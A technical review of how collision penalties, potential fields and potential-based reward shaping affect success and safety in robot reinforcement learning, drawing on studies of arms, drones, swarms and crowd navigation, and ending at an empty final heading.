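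Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, studied a task where a collision does not prevent success. A simulated robot arm moves its hand to a goal past two pillars, and the straight line to every goal crosses at least one of them. The pillars are not solid, so the hand can pass through one and still reach the goal, with a penalty of 0.2 for each step inside. The success rate therefore stays near 100% even for policies that collide in 80% of episodes, so Hao uses the safe success rate as the main measure.

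The policy receives no information about the pillars, so it can learn where they usually stand only through the reward. To teach it to keep its distance, Hao added a dense safety term called an artificial potential field. For each pillar, the penalty per step is

1.5 × ((8 − c)/8)²

where c is the distance in centimetres between the hand and the pillar's surface. The penalty is 1.5 at the surface and inside the pillar, about 0.38 at a distance of 4 cm and zero from 8 cm outwards.

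Over 30 seeds with and without the safety term, the average closest approach was 47.9 mm with the term and 9.6 mm without it. On pillars with the 3 cm radius used in training, the safe success rate was 94.3% with the term and 92.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The plain success rate at the end of training was 93.5% with the term and 99.0% without it. The missed goals were mostly at the far edge of the target area, and Hao did not establish why. Avoiding contact could not turn any failed episodes into successes here, because contact had not caused the failures.

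The benefit of the safety term appeared when Hao tested the same policies on thicker pillars. Since the policies cannot detect the pillars, they follow the same paths whatever the pillars' size, and a path that clears a thin pillar by 1 cm hits a thick one. At a radius of 5.5 cm, the safe success rate was 89.4% with the safety term and 9.5% without it.

Hao also varied the weights of both safety terms. The first row below averages 30 seeds, and each of the other rows averages 10. The potential-field rows keep the collision penalty at 0.2.

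| Safety term and weight | Closest approach | Safe success, 3 cm pillars | Safe success, 5.5 cm pillars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty, 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| Collision penalty, 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 8.8% |
| Collision penalty, 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 18.0% |
| Potential field, 0.75 | 25.0 mm | 91.0% | 51.8% |
| Potential field, 1.5 | 46.5 mm | 95.2% | 89.8% |
| Potential field, 3.0 | 67.8 mm | 55.6% | 54.4% |

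Raising the collision penalty fifty-fold reduced collisions with the 3 cm pillars from 6.5% to 1.0% of episodes, but the safe success rate hardly changed because the policy also reached the goal less often. Nearly every episode with a collision still reached the goal, so plain success is roughly the safe success rate plus the collision rate. By that estimate, plain success fell from about 99% to about 91%.

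On the thick pillars, the safe success rate across the same ten seeds rose from 11.6% without the potential-field term to 51.8% and then 89.8% as the weight increased, before falling to 54.4% at a weight of 3.0. Three of the ten policies trained at 3.0 never learned to reach the goal. On the thin pillars, the rate also fell sharply at 3.0 but did not clearly rise before that. The rise therefore comes from testing on obstacles that the policy had not trained with, while the fall comes from training.

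### When a collision ends the episode

*Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (Díez and Aznar, 2026) measured how much a stricter rule changes the results of trained policies. Four simulated robots with cameras explore a corridor divided into 22 sectors. Two evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly vary the best-scoring networks instead of following gradients, each produced a controller. Both algorithms used the same reward, which included a penalty of 10 for a collision. One controller mostly drives forwards, while the other turns more often and keeps further from obstacles.

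| Controller | Sectors explored, robots recover after a collision | Sectors explored, robots halt for good |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 20.38 | 11.48 |
| Cautious | 19.44 | 13.61 |

Each figure averages 100 trials. Díez and Aznar did not retrain the controllers for the stricter rule. A halted robot stops exploring and becomes an obstacle for the others. The more cautious swarm did worse by about one sector when robots could recover, but better by about two when they couldn't. The collision penalty was the same throughout, so this comparison does not test the effect of a safety weight. However, if a heavier penalty made a swarm more cautious, it could look harmful under one rule and helpful under the other.

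If a collision ends the episode during training, the robot loses both the penalty, λ, and the further return it could have expected from continuing, V. With a penalty of 10, a reward of 10 for arriving and an 80% chance of reaching the goal, the total loss is 10 + 8 = 18, ignoring discounting and rewards for progress. Ending the episode therefore nearly doubles the effective penalty, although the published weight stays the same.

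When V is negative, ending the episode reduces the effective penalty for a collision. This may explain why the policy without the potential field collided in every episode of Hao's preliminary runs, where collisions ended episodes. At every step, Hao's reward subtracts 0.05 plus the distance to the goal in metres. If the preliminary runs used the same reward, a hand that stays 0.3 m from the goal for all 100 steps scores −35, whereas one that hits a pillar on the fifth step scores about −2. Reaching the goal is better than either, but a policy that has not yet learned to do so scores higher by crashing early. Hao made collisions non-terminal because the comparison would otherwise have measured a failure to learn instead of the effect of the safety term.

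Ending an episode at a collision can also deprive a policy of practice. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a wheeled robot with a laser scanner to cross cluttered rooms. The usual procedure moves the robot to a new starting point with a new goal after its first collision. They instead let it continue in the same place until it had collided K times. Each collision still carried a penalty of 10, and the algorithm still treated it as an ending when estimating future reward. The robot therefore got more practice near difficult obstacles without a weaker training signal against collisions.

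In testing, any collision counted as a failure, so every success was collision-free. With K = 2, the success rate rose from 93% to 96% in the training environment and from 74% to 80% in an unfamiliar one, averaged over ten seeds. These gains equal 1.5 and 3 tasks out of 50. The difference in training speed was clearer. The robot reached success rates of 50%, 70% and 80% with at least 36.7% fewer training steps than under the usual procedure.

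Wang and colleagues also trained policies with K, the number of collisions allowed, set to 3, 5, 10 and 50, while keeping the safety weight fixed. Small values worked best, and at 50 the robot did worse than with immediate resets. They suggest that this is because a stuck robot fills its training data with almost identical collisions. When they discarded collisions in which the robot's heading had barely changed, the gap between the best and worst K in the unfamiliar environment shrank from 9.4 points to between 1.8 and 4.6, which supports that explanation.

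### Reading a success figure

The collision rule determines how much a success rate already says about safety.

| What happens on contact | What the success rate includes | Likely effect of fewer collisions on success |
|---|---|---|
| Robot passes through | Almost nothing about contact | None directly, while detours may lower it |
| Robot slides | Contact that did no harm or gave a shortcut | Little or none |
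| Robot stops but may continue | Failures of robots that got stuck | A rise if the robot gets stuck less often |
| Episode ends as a failure | Every collision, as a failure | A rise unless other failures replace the collisions |

Some studies allow a limited number of collisions. In *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020), sliding is off and an episode fails if the robot exceeds 40 collisions. Kadian and colleagues used the same limit after finding that robots with more collisions than that were typically stuck. Under this rule, an episode with as many as 40 collisions can still count as a success.

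The path planner from the earlier sweep falls under the last row of the table, so part of its rise in success may come from how success is defined. SafeVLA does not fall under that row, so its small lead over FLaRe would have to come from finishing more tasks.

Reported collision rates also need care, because some programs register a collision only when the robot fails to move. Pham and colleagues found that when robots could slide along obstacles, this method missed the contact in 78–88% of the episodes that had any. A safety term that relied on it would seldom penalise a sliding robot.

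A reader can work out the safe success rate when a study gives the share of successes that involved contact. Under sliding, OmniNav's success rate was 67.5% and ETP-R1's was 64.6%. But 56.8% of OmniNav's successes involved contact, as did 41.7% of ETP-R1's, so their safe success rates were 29.2% and 37.7%. Under blocking, ETP-R1 also had the higher plain success rate, at 50.5% to OmniNav's 31.4%. Similarly, a researcher who chose between safety weights by plain success under sliding could pick the one with the lower safe success rate.

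## Safety terms that help the robot learn

A robot receives a collision penalty only once, after it collides. A dense safety term, such as a penalty that grows as the robot nears an obstacle, gives feedback earlier, on the actions that lead up to the collision. This earlier feedback can bring an imperfectly trained policy closer to the best one, although no penalty can raise the return of a perfectly trained policy.

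### Five steps to a wall

In this invented example, a robot starts five steps from a wall. At each step it either keeps driving toward the wall or turns away permanently. The collision carries a penalty of 10, and the dense term spreads the same total penalty over the approach.

| Step | Steps left to the wall | Collision penalty only | Dense term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
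| 3 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| 5 | 0 (collision) | −10 | −4 |

An untrained policy that drives on half the time hits the wall in 1 episode out of 32. In the other 31, the collision penalty does not apply, so the policy learns nothing about the wall. The dense term applies as soon as the robot takes the second step, which happens in 1 episode out of 4, or eight times as often.

The dense term also gives a clearer signal about each action. After the third step, this policy crashes one time in four, so the collision penalty for that step averages 2.5. But training has to estimate that average from outcomes that are either 0 or −10. The dense term subtracts 2 immediately, whatever the robot does next. With enough episodes the robot would learn to turn away under either penalty, so the benefit of the dense term is faster learning.

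A study may find more successes with a dense safety term for several reasons. Denser feedback may help the robot learn faster. The robot may also collide less, which matters where collisions cause failures or count as failures. Or the term may give the policy information about obstacles that it would otherwise lack during training. Comparing a dense and a sparse penalty for the same hazard would isolate the effect of denser feedback, and supplying the obstacle information without a penalty would isolate the effect of that information.

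### Early feedback that cancels out

A dense term can also change which policy is best. If the robot's goal is two steps from the wall, the term in the table penalizes the robot by 3 on every visit, even if it never touches anything. In the robot-arm study, Hao wanted the potential field to change the best policy in this way.

Potential-based shaping gives early feedback without this side effect. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for each step

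F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. In the wall example, take γ = 1 and let the potential be 0 at five and four steps from the wall, −1 at three, −3 at two and −6 at one. The first four steps then earn 0, −1, −2 and −3. The collision ends the episode, where the potential is 0, so the fifth step earns +6. Together with the collision penalty of 10, that makes −4. These are the same numbers as in the dense column.

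The two methods differ when the robot turns away after the third step. The plain dense term leaves it with a loss of 3, whereas shaping pays the 3 back as the robot returns to a safe distance. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the last potential is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. It depends on where the robot starts and not on what it does, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

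*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that for potential-based shaping to leave the best policy unchanged in finite episodes, every state that ends an episode must have a potential of zero. The potential can be inaccurate or change during training without breaking this guarantee. Ng, Harada and Russell proved the original result in 1999, and according to *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), no other form of shaping guarantees an unchanged best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) warns that a reward for the plain difference in potential, without the factor γ, can favour staying in a safe state over taking a risky route to the goal.

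Multiplying Φ by 10 or 100 therefore leaves the best policy unchanged. A potential-based safety term can affect how the robot learns that policy, but no weight will make a perfectly trained robot more careful.

### A crowd denser than in training

In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) trained a robot to reach goals in a 3-by-3-metre area with 11 to 16 pedestrians, then tested it with up to 21. Shaping made little difference in familiar conditions but appeared to help in denser crowds. Their shaping potential is lower when the robot is farther from the goal and when more pedestrians are too close to it. They scale down the safety part as more pedestrians come near, so that it doesn't dominate in a dense crowd.

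They do not claim a guarantee that the best policy stays the same. They explain that the theorem assumes the robot can observe the full state, but their robot observes only part of it, while the potential uses the exact positions of everyone in the simulator. However, the cancellation does not depend on what the robot can see. A more direct problem is that their published algorithm does not set the potential to zero when an episode ends, so a robot that runs out of time far from its goal or close to people keeps some of the penalty.

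The table compares training without shaping, with shaping but no scaling, and with both. All three include a collision penalty, so the comparison tests turning the added term on or off. Each figure is a safe success rate averaged over five seeds, with 100 episodes per seed.

| Pedestrians | No shaping | Shaping, no scaling | Shaping with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 95.8% | 97.8% | 96.2% |
| 15 | 95.6% | 93.2% | 94.8% |
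| 17 | 92.6% | 91.6% | 94.0% |
| 19 | 88.0% | 90.8% | 93.6% |
| 21 | 79.6% | 80.4% | 86.4% |

At the pedestrian densities used in training, the policies without shaping already succeeded about 95% of the time, and shaping did not clearly improve on that. With 21 pedestrians, the full method raised the success rate by 6.8 points, about two standard errors given the spread between seeds. The robot still reached its goal in more than 98% of episodes and was nearly stationary less than 1% of the time, so it did not avoid collisions by freezing.

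Most of the gain at 21 pedestrians appeared only when the scaling reduced the safety part in dense surroundings, which suggests that a constant weight was too high there. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of safety from the effects of information or feedback, because the potential uses exact positions that the robot does not receive and also rewards progress towards the goal.

### A dense penalty against a sparse one

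*Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon, August 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of denser feedback. It calculates a crowding cost C from the positions of people around the robot. At each step, the reward changes by −λ(C_t − C_{t−1}), so the robot loses reward as it moves into a crowd and regains it on the way out. Like the policy, this term uses only the positions of people within sensor range, so it adds no new information about where they are.

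They trained two existing network designs, AttnGraph and MultiSoc, with this term, without it, and with an older penalty based on distance. They consider the older kind of penalty sparse because it applies only below a distance threshold. Every collision subtracts 10 from the reward and ends the episode. The success rates are averages over three seeds.

| Network and scene | No social term | Older distance penalty | Dense crowding term |
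|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGraph, people crossing a circle | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| MultiSoc, people crossing a circle | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| AttnGraph, corridor | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| MultiSoc, corridor | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The dense term had the highest success in every row. Compared with no social term, it raised success by 4 points for AttnGraph in the circle and 20 points for MultiSoc in the corridor, both well above the variation between seeds. The other two gains, 1 and 2 points, are too small to distinguish from chance. The older penalty lowered success in three rows, so penalizing closeness is not enough to raise success, and the form of the penalty matters. The two penalties also differ in formula and strength, so the comparison does not show that density alone made the difference.

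The crowding term resembles potential-based shaping but lacks its guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. The term omits the discount factor γ, and it does not apply on the final step, so the robot never recovers the reward it lost for the crowding around it just before the end. Even a perfectly trained robot therefore has a reason to prefer uncrowded routes.

Soualhi and colleagues also tested a range of λ values in the circle scene. Larger weights made the robot keep further from people, but too large a weight lowered success because the robot avoided gaps it could have used.

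### Penalties against forecasts

Information about people can raise success without any safety term. In *From Cognition to Precognition*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained a navigation policy called Falcon in scanned buildings with up to six walking people. Falcon's reward includes separate penalties for collisions, for coming within 2 m of a person, and for crossing the path a person is about to take.

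During training, Falcon's network also predicts how many people are present, where they are and where they will walk. The simulator supplies the correct answers. These tasks do not change the reward, but they train the network to extract information about people from its depth camera. Gong and colleagues switched the penalties and the tasks on and off.

| Version | Success rate | Collisions with people |
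|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40.94% | 53.54% |
| Penalties only | 51.24% | 48.11% |
| Counting people only | 51.43% | 46.46% |
| Locating people only | 53.17% | 44.07% |
| Forecasting paths only | 54.00% | 43.88% |
| All three tasks | 53.63% | 44.89% |
| All three tasks and penalties | 55.15% | 42.96% |

Compared with the baseline, the penalties alone raised success by 10.3 points and forecasting alone raised it by 13.1. Even having the network count people, with no penalty for approaching them, helped as much as the penalties. When the network already had all three tasks, adding the penalties raised success by only 1.5 points. Better information could therefore provide most of the gain that the penalties produced alone.

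Both effects may also look larger than they are because of the baseline. Gong and colleagues describe it as a model trained only with an earlier method for reaching a given point, while Falcon started from such a model and trained for another 10 million steps among people. If the baseline did not get this extra training, the training accounts for some of the gain in every other row. The 1.5-point difference is not affected by this problem, but it is only about twice the standard deviation across Falcon's three seeds, so it is a small gain at best.

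The robot stayed outside people's personal space (a 1 m radius) 90.8% of the time in the baseline and 90.4% with the penalties alone, so greater distance does not explain the gain. The third penalty uses people's future positions, so it carries some of the same information as the forecasting task. The experiment did not test the penalties one at a time.

### A safe command for comparison

In a study of small drones, removing the safety term cut success in the hardest task by more than two-thirds, but the size of the effect depended on another part of the system. In *LEARN*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained drones to fly through a field of pillars without hitting the pillars or one another. During the later part of training, a program calculated at each step the safe motor command closest to the one the policy chose, and the penalty grew with the difference between the two. Further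 penalties applied when a drone neared the limit of safe flight or no safe command existed.

This feedback is dense and informative because the program uses exact positions and a model of how drones fly. The trained drones fly without the program. Chiu and colleagues left the term out of early training because it gives no useful guidance to a drone that cannot yet fly.

The comparison of versions used 50 trials per task, each with eight drones. A trial succeeds only if all eight reach their goals without a collision. The full system's critic, a network that estimates future reward during training, has memory.

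| Safety term | Training critic | Straight flight | Goal swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late in training | With memory | 0.880 | 0.480 |
| None | With memory | 0.327 | 0.140 |
| Late in training | Without memory | 0.755 | 0.340 |
| None | Without memory | 0.755 | 0.300 |
| Throughout training | With memory | 0.367 | 0.306 |

In the goal-swap task, where the drones' paths cross, removing the safety term lowered success from 0.48 to 0.14. The share of individual drones that succeeded fell less, from 84.3% to 65.0%, because one collision fails the trial for all eight. But with the simpler critic, removing the term lowered goal-swap success only from 0.34 to 0.30, or two trials out of 50, and made no difference in straight flight.

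The version with memory but no safety term did worse than the version with neither. There is no obvious reason for memory to lower performance so much, so that version may have had an unlucky training run, which would exaggerate the main reported effect of the safety term. The full system scored 18 points higher than the version with neither component in the goal-swap task. The safety term also temporarily reduces the penalties for wasting energy when a drone is in danger, so switching it off removes that reduction too.

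The last row shows that the term's effect depends on when in training it applies. In the goal-swap task, drones trained with the term throughout collided less than those in the full system, but at least one drone failed to reach its goal in 63% of trials, compared with 24% for the full system. A safety term may hinder a drone that is still learning to fly, even if it helps once the drone can fly.

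### Flying where the camera points

A safety term can also help by changing what the robot sees. In *ScanDreamer*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a drone that can fly in any direction but has only a front-facing depth camera. If it flies sideways, it may hit something its camera has never shown. They therefore penalise horizontal flight more than 20 degrees from the camera's direction.

In open space, the penalty for flying sideways nearly cancels the reward for progress. Flying towards the goal at 1 m/s for 0.05 seconds earns a reward of 0.5, but doing so sideways brings a penalty of about 0.47. The drone can avoid the penalty by turning to face the way it flies, which takes little time.

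This is another on/off comparison, with three seeds and 1,560 test episodes for each. A collision ends the episode as a failure.

| Measure | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 96.3% | 89.9% |
| Collision rate | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Distance flown within 30 degrees of the camera's direction | 92.4% | 40.1% |
| SPL | 0.831 | 0.770 |

Success rose by 6.4 points and collisions fell by 6.3, so nearly all of the gain came from episodes that would otherwise have ended in a collision. SPL divided by success was about 0.86 in both versions, which means the drone did not take longer routes to avoid collisions. When Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison without the separate component that handles the final approach to the goal, the penalty again raised success by about six points.

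Both versions already had a collision penalty and a dense penalty for coming within 1 m of an obstacle, so the comparison measures the effect of adding a third safety term. This term teaches the drone to face the way it flies, which gives it information from its camera that it would otherwise miss. The drone keeps doing this after training, so the benefit lasts. Denser feedback about obstacles cannot explain the gain, because the new penalty depends on the direction of flight and not on where the obstacles are.

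### Choosing between finished paths

*Learning Adaptive Safety Margins for Visual Navigation* (Hu, Yuan and colleagues, July 2026) describes a system that only chooses between complete paths. A generator proposes 16 short paths from camera images, and a critic picks the best one. The critic learned to tell expert paths from poorer ones without reinforcement learning.

The critic's score has three parts. The safety part penalises points that lie too close to obstacles and sudden approaches towards them. The efficiency part penalises sharp bends and detours. The critic also learns to adapt the required safety margin to the surroundings, and the balance part ties this margin to the available clearance. Hu and colleagues removed one part at a time and tested each version on the same 300 episodes.

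| Critic | Success rate | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 0.783 | 0.611 |
| No safety part | 0.690 | 0.572 |
| No efficiency part | 0.707 | 0.468 |
| No balance part | 0.633 | 0.585 |

The full critic solved 38 episodes that the version without the safety part failed, and failed only 10 that the other version solved. The choice of episodes is therefore very unlikely to explain the difference, although retraining the critics might change it. The other two parts also use distances to obstacles, so both versions used information about obstacles, and the most likely source of the gain is safety itself. Hu and colleagues report that the robot was vulnerable in tight spaces without the safety part, but they give no collision rates to confirm this.

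Removing the efficiency part also lowered success, because the critic chose so many cautious detours that the robot ran out of time. Removing this part has a similar effect to increasing the safety weight. Success was lower both when nothing rewarded caution and when little limited it, which resembles a curve that rises and then falls as the safety weight increases. However, these results come from three different scoring rules, not three weights on the same term.

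## Heavy penalties: robots that stop, wander or never learn

A large safety weight can make a robot fail at its task in two ways. The penalty may be so heavy that standing still is the best policy under the objective, in which case better training only makes the robot more likely to stop. Or moving would score higher once the robot was skilled, but its clumsy early attempts are penalized so heavily that it learns to stand still before it acquires the skill. The two robots can behave identically. The first problem calls for a smaller weight or a different reward, while the second can also be solved by changing how the robot is trained.

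### When standing still is the best policy

Suppose that reaching the goal earns G, and that a policy reaches it with probability p at an expected cost of c per episode. The policy scores pG − λc. A motionless robot scores 0, so it does better than the moving one when

pG < λc

or, equivalently, when λ > pG/c. With G = 10, p = 0.8 and c = 0.5 contacts per episode, the threshold is 8/0.5 = 16. At λ = 10 the moving robot scores 8 − 5 = 3. At λ = 20 it scores 8 − 10 = −2 and would do better to stop.

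Stopping is the best choice only when λ exceeds every policy's threshold, which is its return divided by its cost. In the cluttered room of the first section, the threshold is 2.5 for the straight route and 8 for the detour, so stopping is best only when λ is above 8. If a policy sometimes reaches the goal and never touches anything, no weight makes stopping the best choice.

The formula assumes that a robot loses no reward by standing still. If the reward subtracts 0.01 per step and an episode lasts up to 500 steps, a motionless robot loses 5. A moving robot that needs 200 steps on average loses 2, so the threshold of 16 rises to (8 + 5 − 2)/0.5 = 22.

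Penalizing a robot for inaction can make it succeed more often. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, trained a four-legged robot in simulation to follow speed commands within limits on such things as joint torque, then tested it on real obstacles. One version earned a reward for following the command, while for the other, failing to follow it counted as a violation, like exceeding a torque limit. When the robot had to climb stairs sideways, the first version often did not move and succeeded in 42.5% of 40 attempts, while the second succeeded in 85.0%. The second version also exceeded its torque limit more often, 1.8% of the time against 0.3%. The experiment did not vary a safety weight, but the result is what one would expect from the threshold when failing to move is penalized.

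Some robots wander instead of stopping. In *Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Lei, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained two four-legged robots to carry a load through a gate 1.5 m wide. They say that robots may refuse to advance and wander locally when the safety penalty is large or the surroundings are complex. They did not test a range of penalty weights, but they compared five training methods in 30 simulated trials each. With MACPO, a method that constrains cost, the robots never collided but arrived in only 2 trials. With two methods that used a fixed penalty, they arrived in 3 and 5 trials and collided in all the others. With the researchers' own constrained method, they arrived in all 30 trials without a collision, so a constraint alone does not make robots wander. Lei and colleagues also attribute the robots' lingering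 in front of obstacles to poor coordination between them.

The reward may be another reason. The robots earn 1 for every step that brings them closer to the destination, lose nothing for a step away from it, and earn 10 for arriving. Two robots that rock back and forth in front of the gate for a full 200-step episode could therefore collect about 100. If the episode ends on arrival, they can earn more this way than by going through. To predict when a robot will stop trying, a designer has to compare the reward for reaching the goal with the most the robot can earn without reaching it, which may be well above zero.

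### When early attempts cost too much

As a robot practices, it reaches the goal more often and makes fewer contacts. In this invented example, skill k runs from 0 for a beginner to 1 for an expert. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 10, the success probability is 0.9k, and the expected number of contacts is 3 − 2.7k.

| Skill | Success probability | Contacts | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 10 | Score at λ = 40 |
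|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.00 | −3.0 | −30 | −120 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.65 | 2.9 | −12 | −61.5 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 8.7 | 6 | −3 |

At λ = 40, even an expert would score higher by standing still. At λ = 10, an expert scores 6, so moving is the best policy, but a beginner loses 30 on every attempt. The beginner can reduce this loss by becoming more skilled or by attempting the task less often, and training pushes it to do both.

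Let m be the share of episodes in which the robot attempts the task at all. Its average score is m(pG − λc). Gradient-based training changes m in proportion to pG − λc, which is negative for a beginner, so the robot attempts the task less and less. Training also raises skill, but in proportion to m, because a robot learns only from the attempts it makes. Write k* for the break-even skill, at which pG = λc. If both changes use the same small step size, the quantity

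m² − (k* − k)²

stays constant during training. The robot therefore reaches the break-even skill only if its initial share of attempts is larger than the skill it still lacks, k* − k. Otherwise m falls to zero first and learning stops.

A robot that starts with no skill and attempts the task in half of its episodes learns the task at λ = 1, where the break-even skill is 0.26, but gives up at λ = 10, where it is 0.83. The switch from learning to giving up occurs at λ ≈ 2.7, but stopping becomes the best policy only at λ = 30. Between these weights, an elevenfold range, the robot fails to learn a task that would earn it more reward than stopping. A robot that starts with a skill of 0.4 still learns the task at λ = 10, where it is only 0.43 short of the break-even skill, and the switch occurs at about λ = 14. Above λ = 30, no amount of initial skill helps.

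The two-parameter model explains how a weight that is harmless for a trained robot can be ruinous for an untrained one. But a real policy has far more parameters, and its attempts rarely divide neatly into trying and not trying.

### Early evidence: an arm and a spaceship

*OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) found problems at both the low and high ends of the four collision penalty weights it tested. The researchers trained a simulated two-joint arm to bring its hand to a target without touching a round obstacle. At every step, the reward subtracted the distance to the target in metres and added 2 if the hand was within 3 cm of it. A collision ended the episode. They used three seeds per weight and 15,000 training episodes, and reported reward and collisions instead of a success rate.

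| Collision weight | Penalty per collision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | The arm never learned to avoid the obstacle |
| 5 | 100 | Reward similar to that at weight 10, with twice the collisions |
| 10 | 200 | Half the collisions of weight 5 |
| 50 | 1,000 | Fewer collisions, but the hand stayed near its starting position |

At a weight of 1, the robot could score higher by crashing, because some targets were out of reach. If the hand can get no closer than 0.15 m, a full episode of 200 steps gives a total penalty of 30, while a collision gives a penalty of 20 and ends the episode.

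*OptLayer* calls staying near the start the "optimal strategy" at a weight of 50, but also states that the penalty discouraged exploration. These are different explanations, and the reward formula fits the second better. A hand that stays on the target for most of an episode earns nearly 400, so, ignoring discounting, moving earns more than stopping as long as the arm has fewer than about four collisions for every ten successes. A trained arm could plausibly collide that rarely, since the policy receives the obstacle's position, but an untrained one probably could not.

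Members of the same group described the dilemma again in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018). They also point out that a collision may become unavoidable before it happens, for instance because the robot kept accelerating when it was already within its minimum braking distance of an obstacle. Since a penalty on impact gives little information about that earlier mistake, a robot early in training may more easily learn to stay still.

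Adding penalties near obstacles does not always solve the problem. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) tested such a penalty on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship has to reach a target without leaving a bounded area. They kept the size of the penalty fixed and varied the margin, the distance from the boundary at which it begins, over six values from 0.08 to 0.23. With ten seeds per margin, the best value differed between tasks without a clear trend, and many episodes still ended at the boundary at every margin. This may be because a wider margin gives earlier feedback but leaves less free space. In the spaceship's corridor, which is 1 unit wide, the widest margin on both sides takes up 46% of the width.

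Dalal and colleagues then compared the penalty, using the best margin for each task, with no penalty and with a safety layer. The safety layer is a small calculation that predicts how an action will change the distance to each boundary and, if necessary, replaces the action with the nearest permitted one. The penalty improved results in the two ball tasks. In the two spaceship tasks, training failed without the penalty, and returns became highly negative with it. The safety layer prevented every violation in all four tasks and gave the fastest learning.

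The spaceship's penalty was heavier than it looks. Dalal and colleagues set it to 1,000 to put it on the same scale as the 1,000 reward for reaching the target. But they describe it as a negative reward for being in the zone near the wall. If it applies at every step there, a ship earns a positive return only if it averages less than one step in the zone per success. Unlike potential-based shaping, this penalty isn't offset by a reward when the ship leaves the zone. A ship that hovered in mid-corridor would have scored about 0, so the highly negative returns suggest that the ship had not learned even that safe but useless policy.

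### Strict enforcement from the first step

A safety rule can also be so strict that a policy early in training has nothing to learn from. Constraints as Terminations (CaT) assigns each violation a termination probability δ and multiplies the current and all later rewards by 1 − δ, instead of subtracting a penalty. Because all rewards in this method are positive, every violation reduces the robot's total reward. After ten consecutive steps with violations, 60% of the later reward remains at δ = 0.05 (0.95¹⁰), 6% at δ = 0.25 and none at δ = 1.

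Chane-Sane and colleagues trained walking policies on flat ground under more than 60 limits, using four seeds. Two strict versions earned a total reward of 0. In one, any violation cancelled all later reward. In the other, δ grew with the size of the violation and could reach 1 for every limit. The successful version started training with δ capped at 0.05 for most limits and gradually raised the cap to 0.25. It earned a total reward of 682.9 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time.

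They suggest that an untrained robot always breaks some limit. Under the strictest rule, its reward is then zero whatever it does, so it cannot learn which steps are better. The beginner in the model above had a reason to stop, but here standing still and stumbling forwards may score the same.

The failures came from letting δ reach 1 from the start for every limit, including those on joint speed and posture. The successful version did this only for collisions of the knees or body and for excessive force on the feet. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of raising the cap on δ gradually, since no version kept the cap at a constant low value.

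More training cannot resolve every conflict between a rule and the task. In the tests on real obstacles, the robot normally had to keep its body level only on flat ground. When Chane-Sane and colleagues enforced this and other style rules everywhere, average success fell from 79.4% to 34.4%, and success on a platform about as high as the robot's body fell from 77.5% to 17.5%. The robot has to tilt its body to climb the platform, so it cannot do so while obeying the rule.

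### A skidding car that cannot freeze

Too much weight on safety can lower success even where stopping is not an option. Lee and Kong (2025), in *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance*, trained a simulated car to recover from a skid on a slippery three-lane road while steering around up to two obstacles. An episode succeeds when the car is stable again and fails if the car spins, leaves the road or hits something. The reward includes a dense safety term based on the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge ahead, one term for progress and another for smooth, stable driving.

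Lee and Kong changed one weight at a time. The table arranges their results by the ratio of the safety weight to the progress weight.

| Safety weight | Progress weight | Ratio | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 78% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 81.8% |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 8.0 | 59% |

The middle row comes from 500 test episodes and the others from 100 each. Raising the safety weight from 0.8 to 1.2 lowered success by 17 points, more than three times the standard error from the choice of episodes. Halving the progress weight, which also makes safety relatively more important, lowered it by 23 points. Because two separately trained policies both did worse, a single unlucky training run is a less likely explanation. The rise from 78% to 81.8% could be due to chance.

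Lee and Kong report that obstacles completely blocked the car's path in 87 of the 500 episodes at the original weights. No policy could therefore have succeeded much more than 83% of the time, so about half of the failures at a safety weight of 1.2 were probably avoidable.

They suggest that the heavier weight made the car too conservative during recovery, but they did not test this. The suggestion is consistent with the safety term, which is positive when the nearest obstacle or edge is more than 5 m away and negative when it is closer. On lanes 3.5 m wide, driving past an obstacle in the next lane usually brings the car within 5 m of it, so a heavier weight lowers the reward for passing. Training at every weight also used recorded human driving, which makes a complete failure to explore less likely, although the human driver succeeded in only about 15% of attempts.

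### Telling the two failures apart

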